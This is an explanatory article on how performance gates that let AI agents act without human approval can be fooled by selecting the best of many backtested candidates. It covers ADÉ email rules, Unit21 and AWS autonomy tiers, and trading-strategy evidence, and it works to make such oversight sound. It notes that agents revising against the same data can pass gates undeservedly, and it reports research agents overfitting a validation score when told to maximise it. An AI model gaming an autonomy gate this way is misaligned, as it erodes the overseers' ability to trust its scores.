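# Backtest overfitting in performance gates for AI agent autonomy

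## How past performance decides what an AI agent may do alone

Backtest overfitting happens when someone tries many versions of a rule or strategy on the same historical data and keeps the one that scored best. Some of the winning score is luck, which doesn't carry over to new cases. The term comes from finance, where a backtest is a simulation of how a trading strategy would have done in the past. The same problem now arises with AI agents because some companies use performance gates, which let an agent act without human approval once the agent, or something it has produced, has scored well enough on past cases. If the agent can keep trying until it passes, the gate may let through work that will do worse on new cases than its score would predict.

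Sublime Security, which sells email filtering, offers ADÉ (Autonomous Detection Engineer), an agent that writes a new filtering rule after an attack gets past the old ones. When ADÉ launched in September 2025, a person had to approve every rule (Williams and Luthra, *Meet ADÉ, the Autonomous Detection Engineer for email*). When the company made it generally available in March 2026, Williams, La and Perennial announced that it could now turn a reported threat into an active rule without an analyst. Prophet Security launched a similar agent in July 2026 that writes detections and checks them against a customer's past investigations (Tarre, 2026, *Prophet launches AI Detection Engineer for security teams*).

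### The ADÉ loop

Sublime Security's product documentation, *ADÉ*, lists the steps in order. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the company's staff, adds detail on how the agent revises a rule.

1. A missed message reaches ADÉ. Either an analyst has marked an unflagged message as malicious, spam or graymail (bulk mail the recipient may not want), or the company's other agent, which triages the emails that users report, has passed one on.
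2. ADÉ examines the message, including its headers, links, attachments and sender, and looks through the existing rules for anything similar.
3. It writes a rule in Message Query Language, the company's own language for describing emails. The rule should describe how the attack behaves, since an attacker can easily change a sender address or a file.
4. It runs the rule over the customer's past email, by default the last 14 days across all active mailboxes. This is the backtest: a test on historical data, as if the rule had been running then.
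5. It revises the rule and searches again. Subordinate agents go through the results and report on correct detections, false alarms and how easily an attacker could evade the rule, and ADÉ uses those reports for the next revision. Williams and colleagues describe the aim as "trying to maximize efficacy".
6. It computes a precision score from the final search. Precision is the share of flagged cases that deserved the flag. If the rule matched four groups of messages and three were malicious, its precision is 75%.
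7. The rule waits for a human to approve it, or goes live by itself if the customer has allowed that and the score clears the customer's threshold.

Automatic activation is off by default. A customer who turns it on chooses the precision threshold, which is preset to 99%, and any rule below it goes to a human. Sublime Security advises customers to keep the threshold high until they have seen how ADÉ performs on their own mail. It also warns that a small number of matches can inflate the score. For example, a rule that matched four groups and got all four right scores 100% and clears any threshold. The documentation gives no minimum number of matches for automatic activation.

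A rule for malicious mail quarantines whatever it matches, unless the customer changes that default. Bertiger and colleagues explain that a match on one of Sublime Security's own human-written rules typically sends the message to a model or an analyst for further triage instead, so the company doesn't expect perfect precision from those rules. When a rule quarantines mail directly, a wrong match takes a legitimate message away from its recipient.

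This doesn't mean ADÉ's rules are bad, and most of them raised no false alarms in the company's own benchmark. But the score that the gate checks may be unreliable. The documentation doesn't mention testing rules on mail that wasn't used to revise them, or adjusting for the number of revisions. The gate applies the same threshold to a rule that scores 99% on its first attempt and one that reaches 99% on its fifteenth, although the second score deserves less trust.

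### Why the best score is partly luck

A candidate is one version of a rule, strategy, prompt or agent that could be put into use. A trial is one scoring of a candidate on the historical data. If ADÉ writes a rule, revises it eight times and scores each version once, it has produced nine candidates and run nine trials.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, illustrate the effect of repeated trials with a swindle. Suppose an investment manager emails 3,200 people a forecast of next month's stock market, telling half that it will rise and half that it will fall. After a month he drops the 1,600 who got the wrong forecast and does the same again with the rest. After five months, 100 people have received five correct forecasts in a row. This looks to them like good evidence of skill, and they would need to know about the other 3,100 people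 to see that the manager has none.

An agent can get this result without cheating if it writes twenty versions of a rule, scores them on the same mail and keeps the best. Each version's score depends partly on how good the rule is and partly on how well it happens to suit those messages, so picking the highest score selects for both. Search inflation is the amount by which this selection raises the winner's score above its true performance.

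Revision can also bring real improvement. Suppose a rule wrongly flags a payroll newsletter, and the agent adds an exception for it. The exception raises the backtest score on those 14 days of mail by the same amount whether the newsletter is monthly or a one-off announcement. If it is monthly, the exception will prevent false alarms for as long as the rule runs, but if it was a one-off, the exception does nothing afterwards. Bailey and colleagues describe the trading equivalent, in which a researcher adjusts a system to remove specific trades she knows lost money.

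Telling the two apart requires data that played no part in the choice. Traders call the data used to design or select a strategy "in-sample" and everything else "out-of-sample", and Bailey and colleagues regard a backtest as realistic when in-sample and out-of-sample performance are consistent. Even last year's email is out-of-sample if neither the agent nor its developers have used it to choose anything. Once the agent has revised a rule against an email, that email is in-sample, even if it arrived yesterday.

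Finance ran into this problem before the builders of AI agents did, because a stock has only one price history and a computer can easily test thousands of strategies on it. By 1970, economists were warning that, with enough computer time, one could find a trading rule that "worked" even on random numbers, if the rule was tested on the same numbers used to find it. Searches have since grown much larger. Bailey and colleagues describe a strategy that trades once a month and has four settings: the day to enter, how long to hold, how large a loss to accept before exiting, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. These settings alone give more than 8,000 candidates. Two years later, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* that millions or even billions of tests on the same data were common, and that authors rarely disclosed how many they had run.

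The usual score in this literature is the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above that of a risk-free asset, such as a government note, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by an average of 8 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 16 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Analysts normally quote the ratio per year. To annualize a ratio based on daily returns, they multiply it by the square root of the number of trading days in a year. A trader who picks the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio is in the same position as an email customer who accepts the rule with the highest precision. The 2014 paper uses Sharpe ratios throughout but describes its method as applicable to any other measure of performance.

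### Two gates of other kinds

ADÉ's gate either activates a rule automatically or sends it to human review. Other companies divide autonomy into several levels, which set how much an agent may do before a human has to approve. There is no standard scale. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) finds little established guidance on the question and advises security teams to set the level separately for each kind of action, such as reading data or deleting records. (Zeltser uses the word "gate" differently, for the point where a person approves, overrides or reverses what the agent does.) The two schemes below are known from the companies' own descriptions, which give no measurement of how often an undeserving agent passes.

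Unit21 sells software for investigating fraud and money-laundering alerts. *Progressive autonomy* (Perelman, 2026) describes five levels of autonomy, and a customer chooses one for each queue of alerts. At L1 the AI is off. At L2 the agent runs only when an analyst starts it. At L3 it investigates every alert on arrival and prepares a summary for the analyst. At L4 it also recommends whether to close the alert or escalate it, and the analyst approves or overrides the recommendation. At L5 it closes certain low-risk false alarms by itself, and people check a random sample of the closed cases. The company's product page has a four-level version with the same top level.

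The evidence for moving up a level comes from a backtest and a review of live cases. Before a newly configured agent works on a live queue, the customer backtests it on historical alerts. Unit21 describes the benchmark as a "golden set", years of alerts that the customer's best analysts have already decided. Once the agent is live, reviewers sample cases where it agreed with the analysts and cases where it didn't. Perelman reports that most teams spend one to two months at L2 before moving to L3, but gives no score that a queue has to reach. A team moves up when it trusts the output, so this gate rests on judgement informed by a backtest, and its strictness will vary between customers.

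Amazon's cloud division takes the opposite approach and puts numbers on everything. The design in AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* gives each agent a score from 0 to 100, computed over a rolling window of its last 50 actions. The score is a weighted average of accuracy (25%), safety (20%), consistency (20%), compliance (20%) and efficiency (15%). It places the agent in one of four tiers:

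| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| T1, Probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
| T2, Supervised | 41–70 | Write as well; a human approves high-risk actions |
| T3, Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify; people review anomalies |
| T4, Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

Every new agent starts at T1, however well it did in tests. To move up, it must keep its score above the promotion threshold for the entire window. The threshold is five points above the bottom of the new tier's range, so an agent needs 96 to enter T4 but stays there until it falls to 91. This gap stops an agent near the boundary from moving repeatedly between tiers. An agent is demoted immediately if its safety score drops below a separate floor or the system detects an injection attack, meaning text planted to hijack the agent's instructions. Rejections by human operators also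 limit the safety score. If operators reject 30% of the actions an agent proposes, its score can't exceed 70.

An agent with an accuracy score of only 84 would still reach a composite score of 96 if it had full marks on the other four dimensions. A 96 in this design therefore doesn't mean that the agent gets 96% of its cases right, and the design sets a separate floor for safety but none for accuracy. AWS offers the weights and boundaries as a starting template for builders to adapt.

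### What the gate judges, and where selection gets in

Depending on the scheme, a gate can test something the agent has made, a new version of the agent, or the agent's own track record. Repeated selection can affect all three, but the trials accumulate in different places, so anyone counting them has to know where they occur.

ADÉ's gate judges the rule the agent produces, and most of the selection happens within a single job, as the agent revises the rule against the same mail. Analysts can also cancel and restart jobs, and restarting one after a disappointing score adds another round of trials on nearly the same data. A customer with many missed attacks also runs many jobs, each of which could pass by luck.

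The AWS design also contains a "delivery gate", which judges versions of the agent. Any change to the prompt, configuration or tool definitions triggers a test run on cases with known right answers, some of them hostile, and one unauthorized tool call in a hostile case blocks the release. This standard is strict for a single attempt, but developers whose version fails will change something and run the same cases again. By the tenth version, they know a good deal about which cases the earlier versions failed. Even resubmitting an unchanged version counts as a trial, since a language model may behave differently between runs. Unit21's backtest can have the same problem. Its customers tune an agent's configuration partly by looking at cases where the agent and the analysts disagreed. If they then score the new configuration on those same cases, the golden set is no longer new data.

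AWS assigns tiers based on an agent's track record on live cases. Selection still plays a part, even though nobody picks a winner from a list, because the window moves forward with every action. An agent just below a boundary gets another chance at promotion each time it acts, and one lucky stretch may be enough. The five-point margin makes this harder, though how much harder depends on how noisy a 50-action score is. The number of agents also matters, because a company that runs 200 of them will tend to find the luckier ones in the top tier. AWS also leaves open whether a new version of an agent keeps the tier that the old version earned. If it does, the new version gets its permissions based on a different agent's record.

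### A gate with known numbers

A candidate's true performance matters most but can't be observed at a real gate, so this example uses a made-up gate, simplified from the email case, where it can be set in advance. An agent writes email-filtering rules. Each candidate rule has flagged 200 past messages, and people have determined which were malicious. A rule may quarantine mail by itself if its precision on those messages is at least 0.95, which means at least 190 of the 200 were malicious.

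Now suppose that every candidate rule the agent writes has a true precision of 0.90, meaning that over the long run nine in ten of the messages it flags are malicious and one in ten is legitimate. No candidate deserves to pass. The difference between 0.90 and 0.95 matters to recipients, because for every hundred messages flagged, a rule at 0.90 quarantines ten legitimate ones and a rule at 0.95 quarantines five.

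On average, such a candidate gets 180 of its 200 messages right, but scores vary because 200 messages are only a sample. One candidate might get 176 right and another 183. To pass, a candidate needs 190. A single candidate will rarely score that high, but an agent that can submit as many as it likes will eventually produce one that does. The gate will then record a precision of 0.95 for a rule whose true precision is 0.90.

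Assuming that every candidate is equally good leaves chance as the only reason for one to outscore another, so anything the winner scores above 0.90 is search inflation. The assumption is unrealistic, since a real search would find some better rules along with the lucky ones.

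## How much the best of many scores overstates

Search inflation depends on how noisy each score is and how many candidates are compared. A short formula gives its size when the candidates are equally good and their scores are independent. Real searches meet neither condition, which usually makes the inflation smaller, but an agent that revises its rules by studying their errors on the same data can make it much larger.

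### The noise in one score

Take a single rule that nobody chose for its score. If it flags n messages, and each is malicious with probability p independently of the others, its measured precision will vary around p with a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a rule's true precision is 0.90 and it flags 200 messages, the standard error of its measured precision is √(0.90 × 0.10/200) = 0.021, or about two percentage points. The rule could easily score 0.92 by chance, but a score of 0.95 would be more than two standard errors above its true precision.

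The formula holds only if the messages are independent. If an attacker sent the same email to fifty employees, the fifty matches are closer to one case than to fifty, so the real standard error is larger than the formula gives.

### The expected maximum

Now suppose that N candidates have the same true precision and independent scores, and that each score follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. On average the best of them will be about

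p + K(N) × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where K(N) is the number of standard errors by which the highest of N scores exceeds the true value. Bailey and colleagues use this approximation:

K(N) = (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed score falls less than z standard errors above its mean. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability to a number of standard errors. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 because 99% of scores fall less than 2.33 standard errors above the mean. The constant e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577.

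The formula comes from extreme value theory. A single score has a 1/N chance of exceeding Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), so on average one of the N scores will exceed it. This level is a slightly low estimate of the best score. For large N, the best of N normal scores follows the Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on the right. Its mean lies γ units above that estimate, where one unit is the distance from Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) to Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)). With 100 candidates, the two levels are 2.33 and 2.68, which gives K(100) = 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53.

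The approximation is slightly too high when N is small. For ten candidates it gives 1.57, while the exact figure is 1.54 (Smith and Winkler 2006, reproduced in Ben-Haim 2019, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*).

K(N) grows slowly, from 1.57 for 10 candidates to 2.53 for 100, 3.26 for 1,000, 3.86 for 10,000 and 4.87 for a million. It does so because the bell curve thins out quickly, with the chance that a score lands at least z standard errors above the mean shrinking roughly like e to the power −z²/2. The best of N scores typically reaches the z at which that chance is about 1/N, which is roughly √(2 ln N). Bailey and colleagues give this value as an upper bound on K(N). The first ten trials therefore add more inflation than the next ninety, and a gate designer who treats ten attempts as harmless has already accepted most of the inflation that a hundred would produce.

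The same factor applies to any score that is roughly normally distributed. For a strategy with no skill, the annualized Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1, so Bailey and colleagues expect the best of ten such strategies to show a Sharpe ratio of 1.57. A strategy with just seven on/off settings has 128 versions, and if none has skill, the expected Sharpe ratio of the best is more than 2.6.

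### How often an undeserving rule passes

In the running example, the standard error is 0.0212 and K(100) is 2.53, so the expected best score of 100 candidates is about 0.90 + 2.53 × 0.0212 = 0.954. This exceeds the pass mark, even though every candidate's true precision is 0.90.

The exact value is lower, at about 0.949. The number of correct flags out of 200 follows a binomial distribution, which the normal curve only approximates. Precision can't exceed 1, so when the true value is 0.90 there is less room above it than below, and high scores are rarer than they would be under the normal curve. This asymmetry accounts for about 0.004 of the difference, and the slight overshoot in K(100) accounts for the rest.

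For a gate, the chance of a false pass matters more than the average overstatement. If passing requires at least 190 of 200 correct, a candidate with a true precision of 0.90 passes with probability 0.0081. With N such candidates, all independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.0081)^N. This is 0.8% for one candidate and 8% for 10. It first exceeds 50% at 86 candidates, and reaches 56% for 100 and over 99.9% for 1,000.

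More than half of the searches pass even though the average best score is just under 0.95. Scores move in steps of one message, and in about a quarter of searches the best rule gets exactly 190 right, which is enough to pass.

The table below gives exact binomial values for other sample sizes, again assuming that every candidate has a true precision of 0.90. Each cell gives the expected best score and then the chance that at least one candidate reaches 0.95.

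| Messages flagged by each rule | 1 candidate | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (19 right to pass) | 0.900; 39% | 0.986; 99% | 1.000; over 99.9% | 1.000; over 99.9% |
| 50 (48 right to pass) | 0.900; 11% | 0.960; 69% | 0.987; over 99.9% | 1.000; over 99.9% |
| 200 (190 right to pass) | 0.900; 0.8% | 0.931; 8% | 0.949; 56% | 0.961; over 99.9% |
| 500 (475 right to pass) | 0.900; under 0.1% | 0.920; under 0.1% | 0.932; 0.4% | 0.941; 3% |

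With 1,000 messages per rule, fewer than one in 100,000 searches produces a false pass, even with a thousand candidates per search. More data helps this much because the noise shrinks while the pass mark stays five points above the true precision. If the true precision were 0.94, the gap would be one point and the same amount of data would help much less.

The normal approximation fails in the top row, where it gives an expected best score of 1.006 for ten candidates with 20 messages each. This is impossible because scores cannot exceed 1. With only a few dozen cases, it is better to use the binomial distribution directly.

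Language-model systems show the same pattern. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied systems that repeatedly revise their own prompts, tools or programs and keep changes that improve their score. Each loop reused the same selection tasks throughout. With 16 tasks, the final program scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on them than on tasks held back from the loop. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Using 16 times as many tasks cuts the standard error to a quarter, which alone would reduce the gap to about 3 to 5 points.

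### Why narrow rules crowd the top

Precision is calculated only over the messages a rule flags, so its denominator varies from rule to rule, unlike that of an accuracy score on a fixed exam. Each condition an agent adds to a rule tends to reduce the number of flagged messages, which makes the precision score noisier.

A rule with a true precision of 0.80 that flags 20 messages has about a 1.2% chance (0.80^20) of getting all 20 right. Among 100 such rules with independent scores, there is a 69% chance that at least one does so. If the gate requires 95% precision and sets no minimum sample size, 19 out of 20 is enough to pass. A single rule then has a 7% chance of passing, and there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of the 100 passes. With only four flagged messages, even a rule that is right half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of a perfect score.

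Picking the highest score also favors narrow rules over better broad ones. Suppose an agent writes 50 broad rules that flag 200 messages each, with a true precision of 0.90, and 50 narrow rules that flag 20 each, with a true precision of 0.80. If all the scores are independent, a narrow rule scores higher than every broad rule in about four searches out of five. In those cases, an agent told to maximize precision would hand over a rule that is wrong twice as often as the broad rules it rejected.

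The same problem occurs in machine-learning programs that learn rules from examples. In *Why Is Rule Learning Optimistic and How to Correct It* (2006), Možina, Demšar and colleagues built 300 artificial datasets in which they knew the true precision of every possible rule. Each dataset had 1,024 examples described by ten yes/no attributes, five of them irrelevant. A search for the rule with the highest precision always found one that scored 100%. The true precision of these rules averaged 68%, and because they all had the same score, it could not be used to tell which were better. In *Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms* (2000), Jensen and Cohen had already traced several failures of learning programs to choosing the highest of many scores without adjusting for the number compared.

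The running example leaves out this effect because every candidate has flagged 200 messages. A real gate that tests only precision is fully subject to it.

### When candidates overlap

The calculations so far assume that the candidates' scores are independent. In practice, an agent's ninth version of a rule usually flags most of what its eighth version flagged, so the two scores are correlated.

Suppose 100 rules all flag the same 150 messages and each adds 50 of its own. The shared messages contribute the same number of correct flags to every score, 135 on average, so the scores differ only because of the other 50. In the table, the expected best precision on 50 messages among 100 candidates is 0.987, or about 49.4 correct flags. The winner averages 184.4 out of 200, a score of 0.922. Its inflation is about 2 points, compared with 5 for rules that share no messages. More generally, if every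 pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the normal formula needs an extra factor of √(1 − ρ). Here ρ is 0.75, so the factor is one half.

Overlap also makes a false pass less likely. If all 100 rules flag identical messages, they amount to one candidate, and the chance of a false pass returns to 0.8%. But when the 150 common messages happen to suit the rules, every score is too high, and the whole batch may pass.

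Bailey and colleagues tested 8,800 combinations of monthly trading settings on about four years of purely random prices, and the best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. The formula predicts a best ratio of about 1.9 for 8,800 independent strategies. The gap is likely due to overlap, since many of the combinations differ by a single day of entry or exit and so make nearly the same trades.

Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, examined language models that wrote and revised trading strategies, with about 100 candidates per search. In the searches with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, typically six in ten candidates had returns that almost duplicated those of an earlier one. By one measure, a hundred candidates had only as much variety as six to eight independent ones. If the same were true of email rules, a hundred versions would raise the expected best score to about 0.93 instead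 of 0.95. Another agent's candidates may not overlap this much, but the equivalent number of independent candidates can be estimated from a record of its trials.

### When some candidates really are better

The best score is most inflated when all the candidate rules are equally good. If some rules are truly better, part of the winner's lead is real. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves for its model that differences in true quality can only reduce the bias. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, show how fast the bias falls by simulating a choice among three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, where each estimate had a standard error of 1.

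| Separation Δ | Average overstatement of the winner | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

(Their original paper put the overstatement at only 0.22 for a separation of 1, because of an error in the simulation, and the old figures still circulate.)

The bias shrinks but doesn't become negative. The proof in Ben-Haim's notes compares the winner with the truly best candidate. The winner's score is at least as high, since otherwise it wouldn't have won, and its true value is no higher. The winner's overstatement is therefore at least as large as the error in the truly best candidate's score, which averages zero if the scores are unbiased before selection.

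*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for the cases in between. Let V be the variance of the error in a score, which is the square of the standard error, and let λ be the share of the variation among scores that comes from true quality. The winner's average overstatement is then

√(V(1 − λ)) × m_N

where m_N is the exact expected maximum that K(N) approximates. With λ at 0 this is the case of equal candidates. If half the variation among 100 email rules came from true quality, the inflation would fall from 5.4 points to 3.8, and by the same normal approximation the winner's true precision would be 3.8 points above that of an average candidate.

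The winner's score can therefore be too high even if the search was worth doing. Gelman (2026) makes this point about decisions in general in *The optimizer's curse*, where the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and the choice itself may still be good. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which covers choosing among treatments in randomized experiments, separates two quantities. The first is the gap between the chosen treatment's estimate and its true value, which corresponds to search inflation. The second is regret, the loss from not choosing the best treatment. When all 100 email rules have a true precision of 0.90, inflation is at its highest and regret is zero, because every choice is equally good.

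If instead 90 of the 100 rules have a true precision of 0.90 and ten have 0.96, and the scores are independent, the winner will be one of the ten more than 99 times in 100. Its score will average 0.980, which overstates its precision by two points. The search has still found a rule six points more precise than most of the candidates, and that rule should pass.

If the ten better rules have a true precision of 0.93 instead, the search still tends to improve on the typical candidate, but no rule should pass. The chance that at least one passes is 92%, up from 56% when all 100 were at 0.90, because better candidates that still fall short need less luck to pass. Evidence that the agent's search works therefore doesn't show that the winner meets the gate's standard. The search only has to rank the candidates correctly, but the gate compares the winner's score with a fixed standard, so the score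 itself has to be accurate.

Correcting the scores can make them more accurate without improving the choice. Možina and colleagues repeated their experiment with an adjusted score that pulls each rule's precision towards the average for the dataset, more strongly for rules that cover few examples. At one setting, the mean squared error of the scores fell from 0.119 to 0.009, but the chosen rules' true precision barely changed, from 0.68 to 0.67.

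### When the agent revises after seeing scores

An agent such as ADÉ writes each version in response to the results of the last, so its candidates aren't independent draws. The expected-maximum formula doesn't account for what the agent learns from earlier results, and the number of trials alone no longer determines how much the best score overstates performance.

Suppose an agent's first rule flags 200 messages, 180 of them malicious, and the agent can see which 20 were false alarms. In each revision, it adds an exception that removes one false alarm and a condition that catches one more message it knows to be malicious. If none of these changes applies to future mail, the rule's true precision stays at 0.90 while its backtest score rises by one message per revision. After ten revisions, the rule has 190 right and is certain to pass. If the agent had instead tested eleven independent rules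 with the same true precision, the chance of any passing would have been less than 9%.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), which concerns repeated revision of the software around a language model, proves that the best of N candidates has a score that is too high by at most s√(2 ln N) on average, where s measures the noise in each score. This limit holds even when the candidates differ in quality or overlap. For 100 email rules in the running example, it is 6.4 points. The proof requires the error in each candidate's score to average zero. That is true of a rule written without reference to the data, but a rule written to remove errors on these 200 messages has a score that is too high from the start.

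The limit also applies to an agent that revises, if we count every candidate it might have written. Suppose the agent learns only whether each version beat the previous best. After one trial it can go in two directions, and after two trials in four, so a run of k trials picks its winner from almost 2^k possible candidates. The limit becomes s√(2k ln 2). For ten trials that is 7.9 points, compared with 4.6 for ten candidates written in advance. For 100 trials it is 25 points, which doesn't constrain a rule at 0.90, because a perfect score is only 10 points higher. An agent that reads individual errors learns far more from each trial.

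These are limits, and an actual agent may be far from reaching them. If its revisions correct general faults, much of the rise in the score is real, and if they are trivial, the scores overlap and there is little inflation. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes experiments on eight datasets with research agents based on Anthropic's Claude models. In the main experiments, the agents made real progress. But when the researchers gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score by any means, that score was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

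What the agent can see therefore matters as much as how often it tries. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes machine-learning competitions in which teams submit models repeatedly and learn only their scores on a hidden dataset. By contrast, the loop in *MAGNET* (2026), a system that builds specialized models automatically, examines the current model's errors on an evaluation set and designs fixes for them. It keeps the version that scores best on the same set and stops when that score no longer improves. Its developers warn that a model selected this way may overfit the evaluation set, and they recommend a separate test set for the final result.

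According to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a log of each candidate's results on each task is enough to estimate the inflation in the best score within one round of selection, but measuring the inflation that builds up over many rounds requires tasks the loop has never used.

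## What happened to selected trading strategies on new data

Finance has decades of evidence on search inflation, because strategies chosen for their backtests can be checked against prices from after they were chosen. Most did much worse on the new prices. Luck explains only part of the drop, since markets also change and rivals copy successful strategies.

### Strategies chosen by people

Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2016), in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, compared the backtests and live results of 215 rule-based strategies that investment banks had promoted to clients. The median fall in the Sharpe ratio from backtest to live trading was 73%. LeCompte, in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, gives the median ratios as 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live.

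A longer account of the same study, *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), reports that backtests averaged 10.7 years and live records 4.6 years. Only 18 of the 215 strategies did better live than in their backtest, and 65 had a negative live Sharpe ratio. To check whether the crash of 2008–2009 was responsible, the researchers repeated the comparison with three years of data on each side of the launch, and the median fall was still 62%. Performance fell by 30 percentage points more for the most complex strategies than for the simplest, which is consistent with overfitting because more settings mean more versions to try.

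Search inflation alone could produce a fall this large. A Sharpe ratio measured over 10.7 years has a standard error of about 0.31, so the drop from 1.20 to 0.31 is about 2.9 standard errors. The expected-maximum formula gives inflation of that size for the best of roughly 300 equally good, independent versions, a small search by industry standards. But nobody can say how much of the fall was luck without knowing how many versions each bank tried.

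Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that glitters is not gold*, tested whether backtests at least rank strategies correctly, using 888 strategies that people had written on Quantopian, a website for designing and testing trading algorithms. Each strategy had at least six months of later data. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The gap between backtest and later performance was larger for strategies whose creators had run more backtests, as search inflation would predict.

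The 2.5% figure makes backtests look worse than they are, because six months of returns are a noisy measure of a strategy. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio over six months is about 1.4. If the strategies' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, a backtest that measured them perfectly would still explain only 11% of the variation in six-month results. More elaborate scores may not help much. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (Zheng, 2026) cites a robustness score that its developers calibrated on 359,062 backtests. The score's rank correlation with later market results was 0.013, which is indistinguishable from zero.

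### Separating luck from fading

A strategy that worked can also decline when other investors learn about it and make the same trades. Their buying and selling removes the price differences it relied on.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used dates to separate this effect from luck. They collected 97 characteristics of companies that academic papers had found to predict stock returns. For each one they built a portfolio that buys the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and bets against the fifth with the lowest. They then measured its returns in three periods:

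| Period | Average monthly return | Fall from the original sample |
|---|---|---|
| The original paper's sample | 0.582% | – |
| After the sample ended, before publication | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.264% | 58% |

(The falls come from a regression that compares each predictor with itself, so they differ slightly from what the averages imply.)

Luck in selecting a predictor stops raising its returns when the sample ends, so the full effect of that luck should appear in the middle period. Some traders will have read the paper before publication, which could also lower returns in that period, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% fall as an upper limit on the effect of luck. The remaining 32 percentage points are a lower limit on the effect of publication. Returns also fell more for predictors that were cheap to trade on, as one would expect if traders caused the fall.

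Even a crude search can find effects that last. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) searched 29,000 accounting ratios, with no theory behind them, for any whose past return was more than two standard errors from zero. After the sample ended, these ratios kept 51% of their returns on average, while comparable predictors from published papers kept 53%. The kinds of ratio that did best in 1963–1980 kept their full returns on average in 1981–2004, but after 2004 their returns were only 40% of the original level. If the original returns had been luck, they would have disappeared in 1981, so the later decline must have another cause. Chen and colleagues point to explanations such as the rise of the internet and traders learning from academic papers.

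Other estimates also suggest that luck explains less than half of the published results. *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?* (2022) attributes at least 74% of published predictors' average returns to real effects, and *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* (2022) concludes that at least 75% of the claimed predictors are real. Zheng cites a less favorable re-run of 452 published predictors, in which 65% missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, although a real but weak effect can miss it too.

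Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, looked for predictors of how far a published strategy's performance will fall. The year of publication alone explained 30% of the variation, and the fall was 5 percentage points larger for each later year. Either overfitting or readers trading on the strategy could explain this, because later authors had more computing power and later readers were quicker to trade. But strategies that took more steps to calculate also fell further, which points to overfitting.

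Luck therefore accounted for at most about a quarter of the published predictors' returns, while the banks' strategies lost nearly three quarters of their Sharpe ratios from all causes combined. One likely reason for the difference is that the academic samples averaged 27 years, against 10.7 for the banks' backtests, and luck affects average results less in longer samples.

### Strategies chosen by an AI agent

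In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay (2026) had an agent search for trading strategies and recorded every trial. The agent built each strategy from a menu of approved components, such as a stock's price momentum over a chosen number of days, with one of twenty economic ideas as a hint. In the main experiment, it traded shares from a list of 453 large US companies, and the simulation charged for commissions, spreads, the effect of its trades on prices and the cost of borrowing shares. The agent saw results only for 2017–2021. Gençay then tested the winning strategy on 2022–2025.

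A second experiment used 39 exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of assets such as foreign shares, bonds or gold. Its selection period was 2007–2016 and its held-out period was 2017–2025. The table gives the main results of both experiments. SPY is a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

| Data | Strategy | Sharpe ratio, selection period | Sharpe ratio, held-out period | Held-out return |
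|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stocks | Best found by GPT-4.1 | 1.69 | 0.18 | +4.7% |
| US stocks | Best found by Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.44 | −0.33 | −29% |
| US stocks | Hold all the stocks equally | 1.15 | 0.60 | +40.8% |
| US stocks | Hold SPY | 0.98 | 0.67 | +51.5% |
| 39 funds | Best found by the agent | 0.37 | −0.23 | −21% |
| 39 funds | Follow each fund's own trend | 0.42 | 0.49 | +55% |
| 39 funds | Random weights | −0.57 | 0.55 | +23% |
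| 39 funds | Hold all the funds equally | 0.33 | 0.71 | +108% |
| 39 funds | Hold SPY | 0.42 | 0.85 | +249% |

GPT-4.1 produced 99 valid strategies in 100 attempts. Its best one bets on reversals, using recent price moves and trading volume. It comfortably beat holding the stocks in the selection period but made almost nothing in the held-out period. The 95% confidence interval for its held-out Sharpe ratio runs from −0.80 to 1.14, so even the upper end is well below 1.69.

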